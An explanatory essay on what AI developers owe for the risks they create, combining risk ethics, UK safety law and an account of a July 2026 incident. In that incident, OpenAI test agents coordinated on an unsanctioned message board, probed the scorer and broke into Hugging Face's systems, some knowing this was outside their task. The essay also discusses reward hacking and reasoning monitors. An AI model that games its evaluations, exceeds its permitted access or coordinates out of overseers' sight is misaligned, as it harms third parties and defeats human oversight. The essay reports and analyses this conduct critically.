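# What AI developers owe for the risks they create, and how AI governance is taught and debated

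## What does it mean to say that AI developers create risks?

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, company policies and institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier developers, the small group of companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one. These models increasingly work as agents, software that uses tools to carry out tasks with limited human direction. The strongest models can find flaws in computer systems that the systems' makers missed. When something goes wrong with such a model, people who never chose to use it may suffer. Moral philosophers, lawyers and safety regulators all address what the developer owes those people.

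The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, says in its *Strategy, policy and legal framework* that "those who create risks have a responsibility to manage them". HSE also says that action should be proportionate to the risk, and asks those responsible to concentrate on the dangers that are most likely and would do the most harm, so they do not have to remove every risk. The responsibility does not depend on bad behaviour, since a factory owner takes it on by running a machine, even with good intentions.

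Managing a risk means assessing it, by finding out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. It also means reducing the risk, by changing the activity until the remaining danger is acceptable. HSE's sentence leaves implicit a third obligation, to answer for harm that still occurs. Here, "duty to manage risk" covers all three. A developer can do one part well and another badly. For example, it might test a model thoroughly, learn that the model is dangerous, and still release it with weak safeguards.

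### Hazards, risks and who bears them

A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, such as a model able to break into computer networks. A risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm from a hazard. The same model poses a small risk on an isolated machine and a much larger one on a machine with open internet access. This distinction affects what "create" means in HSE's sentence. Training a model creates the hazard, but the size of the risk depends on who may use the model, where it runs and who monitors it, and the developer does not always make those choices alone.

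An AI developer often creates risks jointly with a deployer, a person or organisation that uses an AI system made by someone else. A hospital that answers patients' questions with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model is a deployer. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the fault may lie in the model, in the way the hospital set it up, or in both.

Self-interest may not be enough to keep risks down, because the costs of an activity can fall on people who had no part in deciding on it. Economists call such a cost an externality. Suppose a developer saves money by running a test with little supervision, and the model being tested disrupts another firm's servers. The developer keeps the savings, while the other firm pays for the repairs.

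Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, as when a company must justify its precautions to a regulator that can fine it. Liability is a narrower, legal obligation to pay for harm that has occurred. For example, a court might order the developer to reimburse the firm for its servers. A company can settle a claim without ever explaining what happened, so payment is poor evidence of accountability.

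Duties also differ in when they apply. Some apply before any harm occurs, such as duties to test a model, restrict access to it and monitor it. A company can breach these without injuring anyone. Others apply after an injury, when someone has to establish what happened, who suffered and whether the developer's conduct caused it. The boundary is blurred in practice, because a company that discovers an accident in progress must both stop it and warn the people affected. Rules set in advance depend on how well their writers foresaw the risks, while claims made after harm require a victim who can identify its source and a defendant who can afford to pay for it.

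### Misuse, misbehaviour and social effects

A developer can create risk by giving other people the means to do harm. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* recounts that Anthropic withheld the model from general release, gave access to a handful of operators of critical infrastructure, and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems. Reports soon followed that unauthorised users had gained access. When someone misuses a model, the developer can reply that somebody else chose to do the harm. That reply is weaker if the developer could foresee the misuse and could have limited access. Misuse of open-weight models raises a different problem, because the developer publishes the trained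 parameters for anyone to run and modify, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

A model may also cause harm that no person chose, by acting outside its instructions. Researchers call such behaviour misaligned. One common form is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developer did not intend. OpenAI's usual example is an old program that was supposed to win a boat-racing game but instead circled to collect the same targets repeatedly. That was harmless, but the same tendency may cause harm in an agent with access to real computer systems. In these cases the developer is most directly connected to the harm, because its training shaped the behaviour.

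Ordinary use of AI can also have wide social effects, without any attacker or malfunction. The European Union's AI Act includes such effects in its definition of systemic risk, which, as Just Security notes, covers reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. By November 2026, at least eight American states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT hurts children, encourages paranoia and gives dangerous medical advice. OpenAI has answered that it built in protections for children and will keep improving the model. Each alleged injury is to an individual, but the number of users makes these injuries a social question. Causation is hardest to trace for this kind of risk because users, families,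 schools and deployers all influence the model's effects.

These routes are easier to separate on paper than in an actual emergency, as Hugging Face found.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Hugging Face runs an online platform on which people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had intruded into part of its production infrastructure. It had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, was still checking whether customer data was affected, and had reported the matter to law enforcement. It did not know whose agents they were, but it thought that the attacker was misusing either a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an open-weight model that had none. Safeguards against misuse also hindered the company's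 investigation. When its staff asked commercial frontier models to help analyse the attack, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder, so the staff used an open-weight model instead.

Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking abilities. The company had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the full extent of those abilities. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the more capable model was a research prototype it had never planned to release, and that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

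Fuller accounts came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study dangerous AI behaviour, published the results of their own inquiry. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them then took part in the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. A press report, Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους και «επιτέθηκαν»*, puts the exact number at 688.

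A kind of cheating led to the attack, and no human directed any of it. Many of the test's tasks turned out to be impossible, which neither OpenAI nor the test's designers had intended. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. In July OpenAI had described the agents as hunting for the test's answers. In METR's reading, they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly expected it to check how they had obtained their answers. Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that the models might not have considered the work cheating, but METR found that some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their assigned task and joined in anyway, while a few declined.

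Who knew what, and when, matters more for the developer's responsibility. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to similar activity in the same hacking test, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, which OpenAI repaired before resuming the tests on 7 July. The company says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the message board existed or why it mattered. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's investigators did not make the connection until after a new alert on 19 July, and when they told Hugging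 Face the next day, it had already stopped the intrusion itself.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed this up as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI's summary concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response. Its technical report, published the same day, uses "could" instead, which admits only a missed opportunity rather than a lapse.

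OpenAI also reported that it monitored its models' written reasoning during much of their training but had not turned that monitoring on for these tests. By its own estimate, the monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate refers to the monitoring OpenAI used in August, which may have been better than what it had in July. Even so, it suggests that an available precaution would have reduced the risk considerably.

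OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July and had halted all training and use of the prototype by 25 July. It later paused some other training, tightened the isolation of its test systems, and required monitoring whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and said others may soon use comparable models for such attacks on purpose.

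METR and Redwood sent three researchers, who spent six days on OpenAI's premises and read or sampled more than a thousand transcripts. They took no fee, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. METR states that no information important to its conclusions was removed without mention. But the terms of the review excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. There is therefore independent evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but almost none of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June.

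OpenAI trained the models, ran them and set the conditions of the test, so the harm did not come through a deployer or malicious user. That makes the case simple in one respect. It is awkward in another because the test was itself a risk assessment, which OpenAI ran to find out what safeguards its models needed. Did the company owe a duty of care to a business that had no part in the test and did not know about it? And how much supervision would have satisfied that duty, given what one of OpenAI's teams had seen in May?

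It is also unclear whether OpenAI should have to pay only if it was careless or simply because the agents were its own, and who should collect if the direct victim would rather not. Hugging Face had to rebuild systems, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue. He instead asked for $100 million in computing power and a full record of the models' activity, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. The first lawsuit came in September from an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* quotes the group's accusation that OpenAI is "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions.

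On 16 November California's attorney general also sued OpenAI. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told his investigators it had lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions, and that it had made 27 of these public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The count is OpenAI's own and does not mean there were 80 confirmed attacks, and no court has yet ruled on the claims. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The July intrusion became public because Hugging Face noticed and disclosed it, which leaves open who can make a developer account for incidents that no victim notices.

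## Why should creating a risk oblige someone to manage it?

HSE's sentence states a duty without giving grounds for it, but philosophers and legal scholars have offered several. The creator of a risk brings about any harm that follows, usually benefits from the risk, often has the most control over it, and may expose people to it who pose no similar danger in return. These grounds support somewhat different obligations, and some apply to frontier developers better than others.

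### Responsibility without blame

If you trip a stranger by pure accident, nobody blames you, but you should still apologise and help them up. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré (1998) uses this example in *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance* to separate responsibility from blame. He argues that people take a chance whenever they act, because they can't know how things will turn out, and that what they have done includes results they never intended. If a motorist accidentally runs over a pedestrian and the pedestrian dies, the motorist has killed them. Honoré extends this argument to businesses and states.

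He accepts such a demanding view because people want their successes to count as their own, and they cannot claim the good results of their choices while disowning the bad ones. Someone who disowned every unintended result would also lose much of their sense of being a person who does things, rather than an object that things happen to.

No employee of OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, but on Honoré's account the attack was still OpenAI's doing, because the company trained the agents and set them running. OpenAI therefore owed Hugging Face an acknowledgement and an attempt to put things right, even if nobody had been careless. This obligation is modest, since Honoré thinks an apology may sometimes be all that responsibility without fault requires. He treats moral blame and legal liability as further questions.

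Honoré also says that the consequences of an action can end where someone else later intervenes. This supports the developer's usual reply in cases of misuse, that somebody else chose to do the harm. His argument is therefore strongest when a model misbehaves without anyone telling it to.

A more practical limit is that somebody has to trace the harm to its cause. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) imagines three chemicals, each of which causes cancer in about five of every 1,000 people exposed. The first causes an otherwise very rare cancer, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1 to 1.5 per cent, so statisticians can detect the extra cases but cannot tell which patients they are. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10 to 10.5 per cent, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Harms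 from everyday use of chatbots may often resemble those of the second or third chemical. If a company owed only apology and repair, it would in practice owe nothing to victims whom nobody can identify. This is one reason for a duty that applies before the harm occurs.

*Outcome Responsibility* (Zellentin 2018) raises another difficulty with making people pay for a problem they blamelessly caused for others who had no part in it, as with historical carbon emissions. Writers usually justify this by pointing to an existing social practice, such as strict liability, which requires payment even from someone who took reasonable care. The difficulty is smaller for a frontier developer, because people already expect companies to answer for dangerous products, and the leaders of the main AI companies have themselves warned of the dangers.

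### Taking the gains and holding the controls

Honoré also defends a principle of taking the rough with the smooth, under which whoever controls a situation that may turn out well or badly can keep the benefit but must bear the risk of loss. Lawyers developed the principle in rules on sales, property transfers and employers' liability for their employees. Honoré sees it as close to a principle of distributive justice, because distributing burdens is the counterpart of distributing benefits.

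Judges reason in a similar way about enterprise liability, the idea that a business should pay for injuries that arise from its activities. Keating observes in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* that judges name fairness among their main justifications, although most scholars explain the doctrine in economic terms.

A frontier developer benefits from the risks it creates, which seems a clear reason for it to manage them. It sells access to its models and raises investment on the strength of their abilities, including some that make them dangerous. Users benefit too. They get help with their work, often cheaply, and a hospital may treat patients faster. It may therefore be fair for users to bear some of the burden, perhaps through higher prices. It's much harder to see why any of it should fall on a bystander who was merely exposed to the risk.

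A separate argument is based on control. People who have no say in how an AI system works, or in who uses it, depend on those who do. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) argue that this dependence puts people at risk of domination, which in political theory means living under a power one cannot influence. They hold that whoever makes the decisions is ethically responsible for the risks those decisions impose on others.

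A developer selects the data used to train a machine-learning model but not the methods the model learns from it, so engineers cannot predict its output as they could with an ordinary program. Douglas and colleagues accept that this loss of control may contribute to responsibility gaps, in which an AI system causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for being responsible. But this is not an excuse for a company, because it still controls whether to train such a system, where to run it and whom to let use it.

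Ignorance is a weak defence for the same reason. In *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, an essay on the Blog of the APA, the AI consultant Alexandra Frye borrows the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between what people know they do not know and what they cannot yet imagine. Companies know that models invent facts and often fail in unfamiliar conditions, so they can test and watch for these failures. Frye would judge them more gently for harm that no reasonable person could have foreseen, but would still expect them to repair it and compensate the victims. The July attack belongs mostly in the first category. OpenAI may not have imagined 700 agents cooperating, but in May one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission.

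The argument from control also divides the duty between developers and deployers. Frye thinks that in business use the deployer usually has the decisive say over a system's goals, limits and monitoring. If so, a hospital that sets up its own chatbot takes on part of the responsibility. A developer that publishes an open-weight model gives up most of its control over the model afterwards, so whether it met its duty depends almost entirely on how carefully it decided to publish.

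### Risks that nobody imposes in return

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the American legal scholar George Fletcher argues that victims have a right to compensation when their injury came from a nonreciprocal risk, one that clearly exceeds any risk they impose in return. A pilot imposes such a risk on the people living under the flight path, whereas two pilots flying near each other expose one another to the same risk of collision. In his view, victims have no right to compensation for injuries that come from the risks everyone imposes on everyone else, such as those of ordinary driving.

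Fletcher uses the theory to explain *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case in which water from a new reservoir broke into an abandoned mine shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The builders had been negligent, but the reservoir's owner was not liable for their mistakes because they were independent contractors. He still had to pay for the damage. Fletcher's explanation is that the owner had brought into mining country a danger that his neighbours did not impose on him. In a district full of mills and reservoirs, each owner would have threatened the others with flooding, and Fletcher sees little sense in making one of them pay without proof of fault.

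Most people a frontier model might harm pose no comparable danger to its developer. A rival that runs equally capable agents is more like the second pilot. Hugging Face is somewhere in between. It hosts models that other people can misuse, but it did not expose OpenAI to a risk like that of several hundred agents attacking its systems.

Fletcher contrasts his theory with one based on reasonableness, under which a court weighs a risk's benefits against its harms. If the benefits are greater, the victim bears the loss. A developer whose models did more good than harm overall would then owe nothing to the people they harmed. Fletcher's theory protects these victims better, although he would excuse a defendant who could not have known about the danger.

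But his theory is more about who pays for an injury than who must prevent it. Many of his examples are risks that courts consider reasonable and will not forbid. The reservoir's owner could lawfully build it, provided that he paid for the flood damage. A duty to manage risk would also require him to take precautions against the flood.

Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no convincing moral reason to think that reciprocity matters. He argues that two considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. For most frontier models, his approach and Fletcher's give the same answer. They differ when the victim could easily have prevented the damage, for example by installing a free security update, or when the victim gains a great deal from the technology.

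### Why not forbid every risk?

All of these arguments need a limit. Driving to work might kill a pedestrian, and a conversation might pass on a fatal case of flu. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker uses such examples to argue that people who follow strict moral rules are hypocritical if they oppose advanced AI, because they endanger others every day.

The central difficulty in the ethics of risk underlies this charge. Ordinary life would be forbidden if every imposed risk violated a right, but if only actual harm did, a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone would have wronged nobody.

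According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, nobody has proposed a credible way to derive a probability threshold below which rights no longer apply, though such a threshold is an obvious solution. A threshold that ignores benefits is also implausible, because people reasonably accept more danger from a speeding ambulance than from a street race.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines a boundary around each person, set by that person's rights, which others may cross with permission. He asks whether they may also cross it without permission if they pay for the damage. He defines full compensation as leaving the victim no worse off than before, and objects that this lets the person who crosses the boundary keep the whole gain. The two might have shared that gain if they had bargained first.

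Compensation also works badly when people can escape detection. Suppose a careless test saves a company $1 million and does $2 million of damage to others, who have a one in four chance of tracing it. By Nozick's reckoning, the company has a 75 per cent chance of keeping the $1 million, worth $750,000 on average, and a 25 per cent chance of paying $2 million, which costs $500,000 on average. The company can therefore expect to gain from its carelessness, so Nozick sees a case for penalties on top of compensation. Compensation, as he defines it, must also leave the victim no worse off, which is impossible if the victim dies, so a developer cannot justify a risk to life by promising to pay later.

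John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, defends a right against the imposition of risk itself in *Towards a Right Against Risking* (2009), cited in Steigleder's *Risk and Rights*. He connects the wrong to autonomy, because a risk takes away safe options even if no harm follows. Someone whose neighbour has secretly laid mines in a field has lost a safe path across it, even if no mine goes off. This explains what the drunk driver does wrong. But ordinary driving also takes away safe options, so the right cannot be absolute, and something else has to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

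Contractualists look for the reason in rules people could agree to live by. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. His followers disagree about whether to consider a person's objection to a risk before or after the outcome is known. After a plane crash, a dead passenger's objection outweighs any other passenger's convenience, so air travel looks unacceptable. Before the flight, each passenger compares a very small chance of death with the benefits of the journey, and few would object.

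Scanlon's followers generally compare objections person by person without adding them up, which has an odd result for AI. A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction gives each person only a one-in-a-million chance of dying from it, far less than the danger most people accept on the roads each year, so nobody has a strong objection. But each person would also lose their family, their country and everything they had hoped would outlast them, and comparing only the chances of their own death leaves that out.

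Hansson's answer is more directly useful for judging a company. He holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that a fair system of risk-taking can override this right if it works to the advantage of the particular person exposed. Driving roughly meets this condition, since most people endangered by traffic also depend on it. This also answers Decker's charge of hypocrisy, because motorists take part in a shared system of this kind, while a developer may be unable to show that it does. The developer would have to explain how its activity benefits, for example, a retired farmer who never uses a chatbot but relies on a hospital that AI agents could disable. Better medicines might be enough, but a large benefit to other people would not.

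*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) turns part of this into a procedure. An analyst identifies the people concerned, records whether each of them makes the decisions, receives benefits or bears the risk, and then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. In July, OpenAI decided to run the hacking test and stood to learn from it. Hugging Face bore some of the risk without being a decision-maker or a beneficiary.

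### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was about to release the model GPT-5, with a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge that is starting to open. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car.

Häggström acknowledges that the two cases differ. GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but eight billion lives were at stake instead of four. Nobody knew the probability of disaster, and the taxi driver at least asked his passengers. Häggström concludes that Altman had an even stronger obligation than the driver to hold back.

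The argument depends on the disputed premise that companies may soon build AI able and inclined to take control from humans. Häggström defends this premise only briefly. He concedes that if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10^30, releasing GPT-5 would hardly be worth worrying about, because crossing the street is more dangerous.

He then considers a risk of one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that gives 8,000 expected deaths, the average number if the same gamble could be repeated many times. Häggström doesn't treat this figure as decisive, because it comes from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and decision theorists have long disagreed about whether such calculations are a sound guide. Including future generations makes the problem worse, since one estimate of 10^16 future people raises the figure to 10 billion expected deaths. Häggström now considers future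 generations a distraction, because the people alive today are reason enough for concern.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that everyone state their "Faust parameter", the highest probability of AI-caused extinction they would accept in order to continue developing AI. Häggström reports that Aaronson's own is 2 per cent. Aaronson reasons that other dangers also threaten humanity and that AI might save us from them. Häggström doesn't give his own number, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts at a double-digit percentage. That estimate is also a personal judgement.

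A 2 per cent limit on the risk from all AI development is much stricter than a 2 per cent limit for each new model. If every release carries an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98 to the power of 35, or about 49 per cent. Companies could reach 35 releases quickly, since each new version of each company's model would count. To keep the total risk across those releases at 2 per cent, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06 per cent, or 1 in 1,700.

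But the releases are probably not independent. If a model turns out to be safe because its developer's methods work, later models built with those methods may be safer than the sum implies. If each model is also more capable than the last, the risk could rise instead. The sum is still a reason not to approve each model in isolation, though it isn't a forecast.

Häggström thinks developers should bear the burden of proof and show convincingly before release that the risk is small. He doesn't think their tests can do this. Testers can try only a small fraction of the situations a model will encounter, and a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities from them. Testing also requires running the model, which can itself be dangerous. That last concern looks stronger after the attack on Hugging Face.

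Häggström draws a parallel with the first atomic bomb test in July 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their colleagues studied the question and judged it very unlikely, but they still recommended further work in their report. Scientists now know that it could not have happened, but the people in charge did not know that when they went ahead. GPT-5's release did not end in catastrophe either, but that outcome cannot show whether the decision was justified, because a decision that risks lives should be judged by what the people making it knew at the time.

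### Can developers answer the charge?

No one knows the probability of disaster, so a developer might reply that critics have no basis for calling it too high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts components whose failure rates engineers know from long experience with unique complex systems, such as the climate or the world economy, whose behaviour is very hard to predict. A new frontier model released into the world economy is more like the second group.

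But an unknown probability need not be small. Hansson describes checking a revolver and concluding it is empty. He would normally say he knew it was unloaded, but if someone pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he would refuse. How sure a person needs to be depends on what happens if they are wrong. Hansson also thinks early signs of danger can justify precautions before there is full scientific proof. Taken to an extreme, this principle would let any imagined danger stop any project. Häggström demands proof of safety and believes no current test can provide it, so his position comes close to a ban in practice. He accepts this and thinks the companies should stop. Asking only for evidence in proportion to what could go wrong would let some work continue.

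Decker would rather weigh the costs against the benefits. Everyone will die eventually, he argues, and advanced AI is the only plausible way to prevent that, so even a substantial risk of extinction may be worth taking. In his view, extinction only brings forward deaths that were coming anyway. But the same is true of every killing. The taxi driver's passengers would still be right to object if he told them they would have died one day anyway.

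His stronger point is that people already risk their lives for much smaller rewards, and he believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Many might, but he has no survey or vote to support this, and Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries want AI development to slow down. Even someone who would happily take a risk for a large reward can object to being exposed to it without being asked.

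Companies also say that if they do not build the technology, someone else will. Häggström counts this among the likely motives of AI leaders, but replies that an explanation is not automatically an excuse. If every company reasons this way, all of them end up in a race that most might have preferred to avoid. The reasoning can also draw new companies into the race, as the industry's history shows. By Häggström's account, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Each group wanted a safer developer in the lead, but its new company added another competitor.

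The argument is strongest when a careful company's withdrawal would leave the field to a reckless one, because staying in might then reduce the total danger. Whether it would depends on facts the company should be able to support, such as whether it really is more careful than its rivals and whether its own progress pushes them to move faster. The argument is also about whether to build a model at all, so it does little to excuse how a company builds one. OpenAI could have turned on its monitoring for the July tests whatever its rivals were doing. How much competition limits a company's choices in practice is a separate question.

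Consent is the hardest issue for Häggström's side. A surgeon needs each patient's permission, but no AI developer could ask eight billion people for theirs. If one refusal could stop a project, almost no project that affects the public, such as a new road or power station, could go ahead. Häggström cites Hansson's view that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström therefore gives up individual consent and argues for collective, democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks nothing like this exists yet.

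Even then, someone has to frame the choice. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise the study of human extinction for relying on the values of a small and unusual group. They say one influential approach combines the beliefs that people should use technology to transcend human biology, that the best future contains the most happiness, and that the distant future should be our overriding concern. They doubt that most people share these beliefs, and recommend that the public help deliberate on such questions. Their criticism applies to those who warn about AI as much as to those who build it, because a computer scientist who chooses a 2 per cent limit has no more democratic authority than a chief executive who chooses a release date.

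### How much risk is acceptable?

Together, these arguments imply that a developer has two obligations to the people it puts at risk. It must take care, because it chose the activity, profits from it and can do more than they can to make it safer. It must also justify the remaining risk with reasons that address the people exposed, not just society's total gain. Neither obligation depends on how likely extinction is. For example, OpenAI owed both to Hugging Face over an attack that killed nobody.

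A duty to manage a risk does not determine how much of it may remain. Honoré and Fletcher were not trying to set a limit, and Hansson's test of a fair system still requires someone to judge what is fair. Aaronson would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction, while Häggström declines to name a figure. Neither offers a method that others would have to accept. Regulators of nuclear power stations and chemical plants have had to work with specific numbers while the philosophical question remains unsettled.

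## How do other dangerous industries apply the principle?

HSE's principle goes back to 1972, when a committee under Lord Robens reported on workplace safety in Britain. The country then had separate laws for factories, mines, farms, explosives, petroleum and nuclear installations, and many detailed regulations under them. Robens wanted one Act to state the basic responsibilities, with regulations and codes of practice to supply the details. Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974. *Reflections on Robens* (Myers, 2022), a review by former HSE staff, counts among the report's central ideas that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it, in consultation with the people exposed.

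### Goals instead of detailed rules

A detailed rule might set the height of a guard rail, while a goal-setting law requires the employer to stop people falling and leaves the method open. Lawmakers then do not have to foresee every future machine. But a firm can treat a general goal as paperwork. The 1974 Act required employers to write a safety policy, and Myers recalls that businesses soon asked HSE for a template. HSE at first refused because it thought the value lay in working out the policy and feared that firms would cut and paste. It later produced guidance, mainly to help smaller companies.

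The goals have legal force. According to Myers, the Act turned the main principles of the common-law duty of care into criminal law. Directors and managers can also commit an offence if their company breaks the law with their consent or through their neglect.

Employers owe these duties to members of the public whom their work may affect, as well as to their own staff, and can breach them before anyone is hurt. HSE notes that in a 1993 case involving the Science Museum in London, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in the section protecting the public means the possibility of danger, not actual danger. The Act covers health and safety, so it would not apply to stolen credentials like those OpenAI's agents found at Hugging Face. A similar law for AI could still make a developer answerable for a badly isolated test before any agent escaped from it.

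Most of these duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable", and a good deal depends on that phrase.

### What is reasonably practicable?

The leading case is *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk had to be weighed against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The mine's owner could omit a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

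Under *Edwards*, a company may have to take a precaution that costs £2 million and prevents £1 million of harm, even though an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. HSE's staff guide *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable") gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. In the many cases in between, HSE presumes that the company will take the precaution unless it proves that the cost is grossly disproportionate.

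HSE ignores whether a particular company can afford a safety measure, so a struggling firm must meet the same standard as a rich one. It also does not accept a practice as good enough merely because the whole industry follows it. A regulator that took HSE's approach would therefore give little weight to OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out for a problem every major laboratory shares. But if a few firms take exceptional precautions, HSE does not demand them of everyone until it has evaluated them and recognised them as good practice.

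Most employers never do a calculation and instead follow good practice that HSE has agreed with employers, trade unions and specialists. Where a technology is too new to have its own good practice, HSE tells its staff to apply existing good practice where it is relevant and then ask what else would reduce the risk. OpenAI's July tests are a fairly easy case, because the company already had monitoring that it could have turned on. Under Asquith's test, OpenAI would have had to show that the burden of turning it on was grossly disproportionate to the danger of releasing hundreds of agents onto other people's systems, and it is hard to see how it could have done so.

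### How much risk does the regulator tolerate?

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides risks into three bands. HSE rules out unacceptable risks whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons. It regards broadly acceptable risks as insignificant. Between them are tolerable risks, which society is willing to live with for the sake of some benefit, provided that someone keeps them under proper control. HSE is careful to say that "tolerable" does not mean everyone would agree to run the risk. For deaths, it gives approximate boundaries:

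| Yearly risk | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 chance of death for a worker | Upper limit of what is tolerable, except for unusual groups |
| 1 in 10,000 chance of death for a member of the public | Upper limit for a risk imposed "in the wider interest of society" |
| 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death for either | Boundary between tolerable and broadly acceptable |
| More than 1 in 5,000 chance of one accident killing 50 or more people | Intolerable for a major industrial site |

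A company that stays below the upper limits must still keep reducing the risk until the burden of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In practice, this requirement does most to keep people safe. HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite", and even construction workers in 1999–2000 faced a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers.

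HSE derived the figure for accidents killing 50 people from the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that, after improvements, it was just tolerable. Officials then extended this political decision about one place to others. Hansson and Scanlon's followers might want a better justification, but at least elected politicians made the decision in public.

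Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of AI causing human extinction that he would accept, is 2 per cent. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000 for every person alive, ten times HSE's limit for the public. Häggström puts the current danger at 10 per cent or more, which would be at least 1 in 200 a year on the same assumption. HSE did not write its guidelines with extinction in mind, and neither man's figure is a measurement. But a chemical company that admitted to such risks would normally have to reduce them or close the plant.

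### What must a company spend?

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people, and it will run for 25 years. The expected number of deaths over the plant's life is 1/10,000 × 20 × 25, or 0.05. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, so eliminating the risk is worth 0.05 × £2,264,000, or £113,200.

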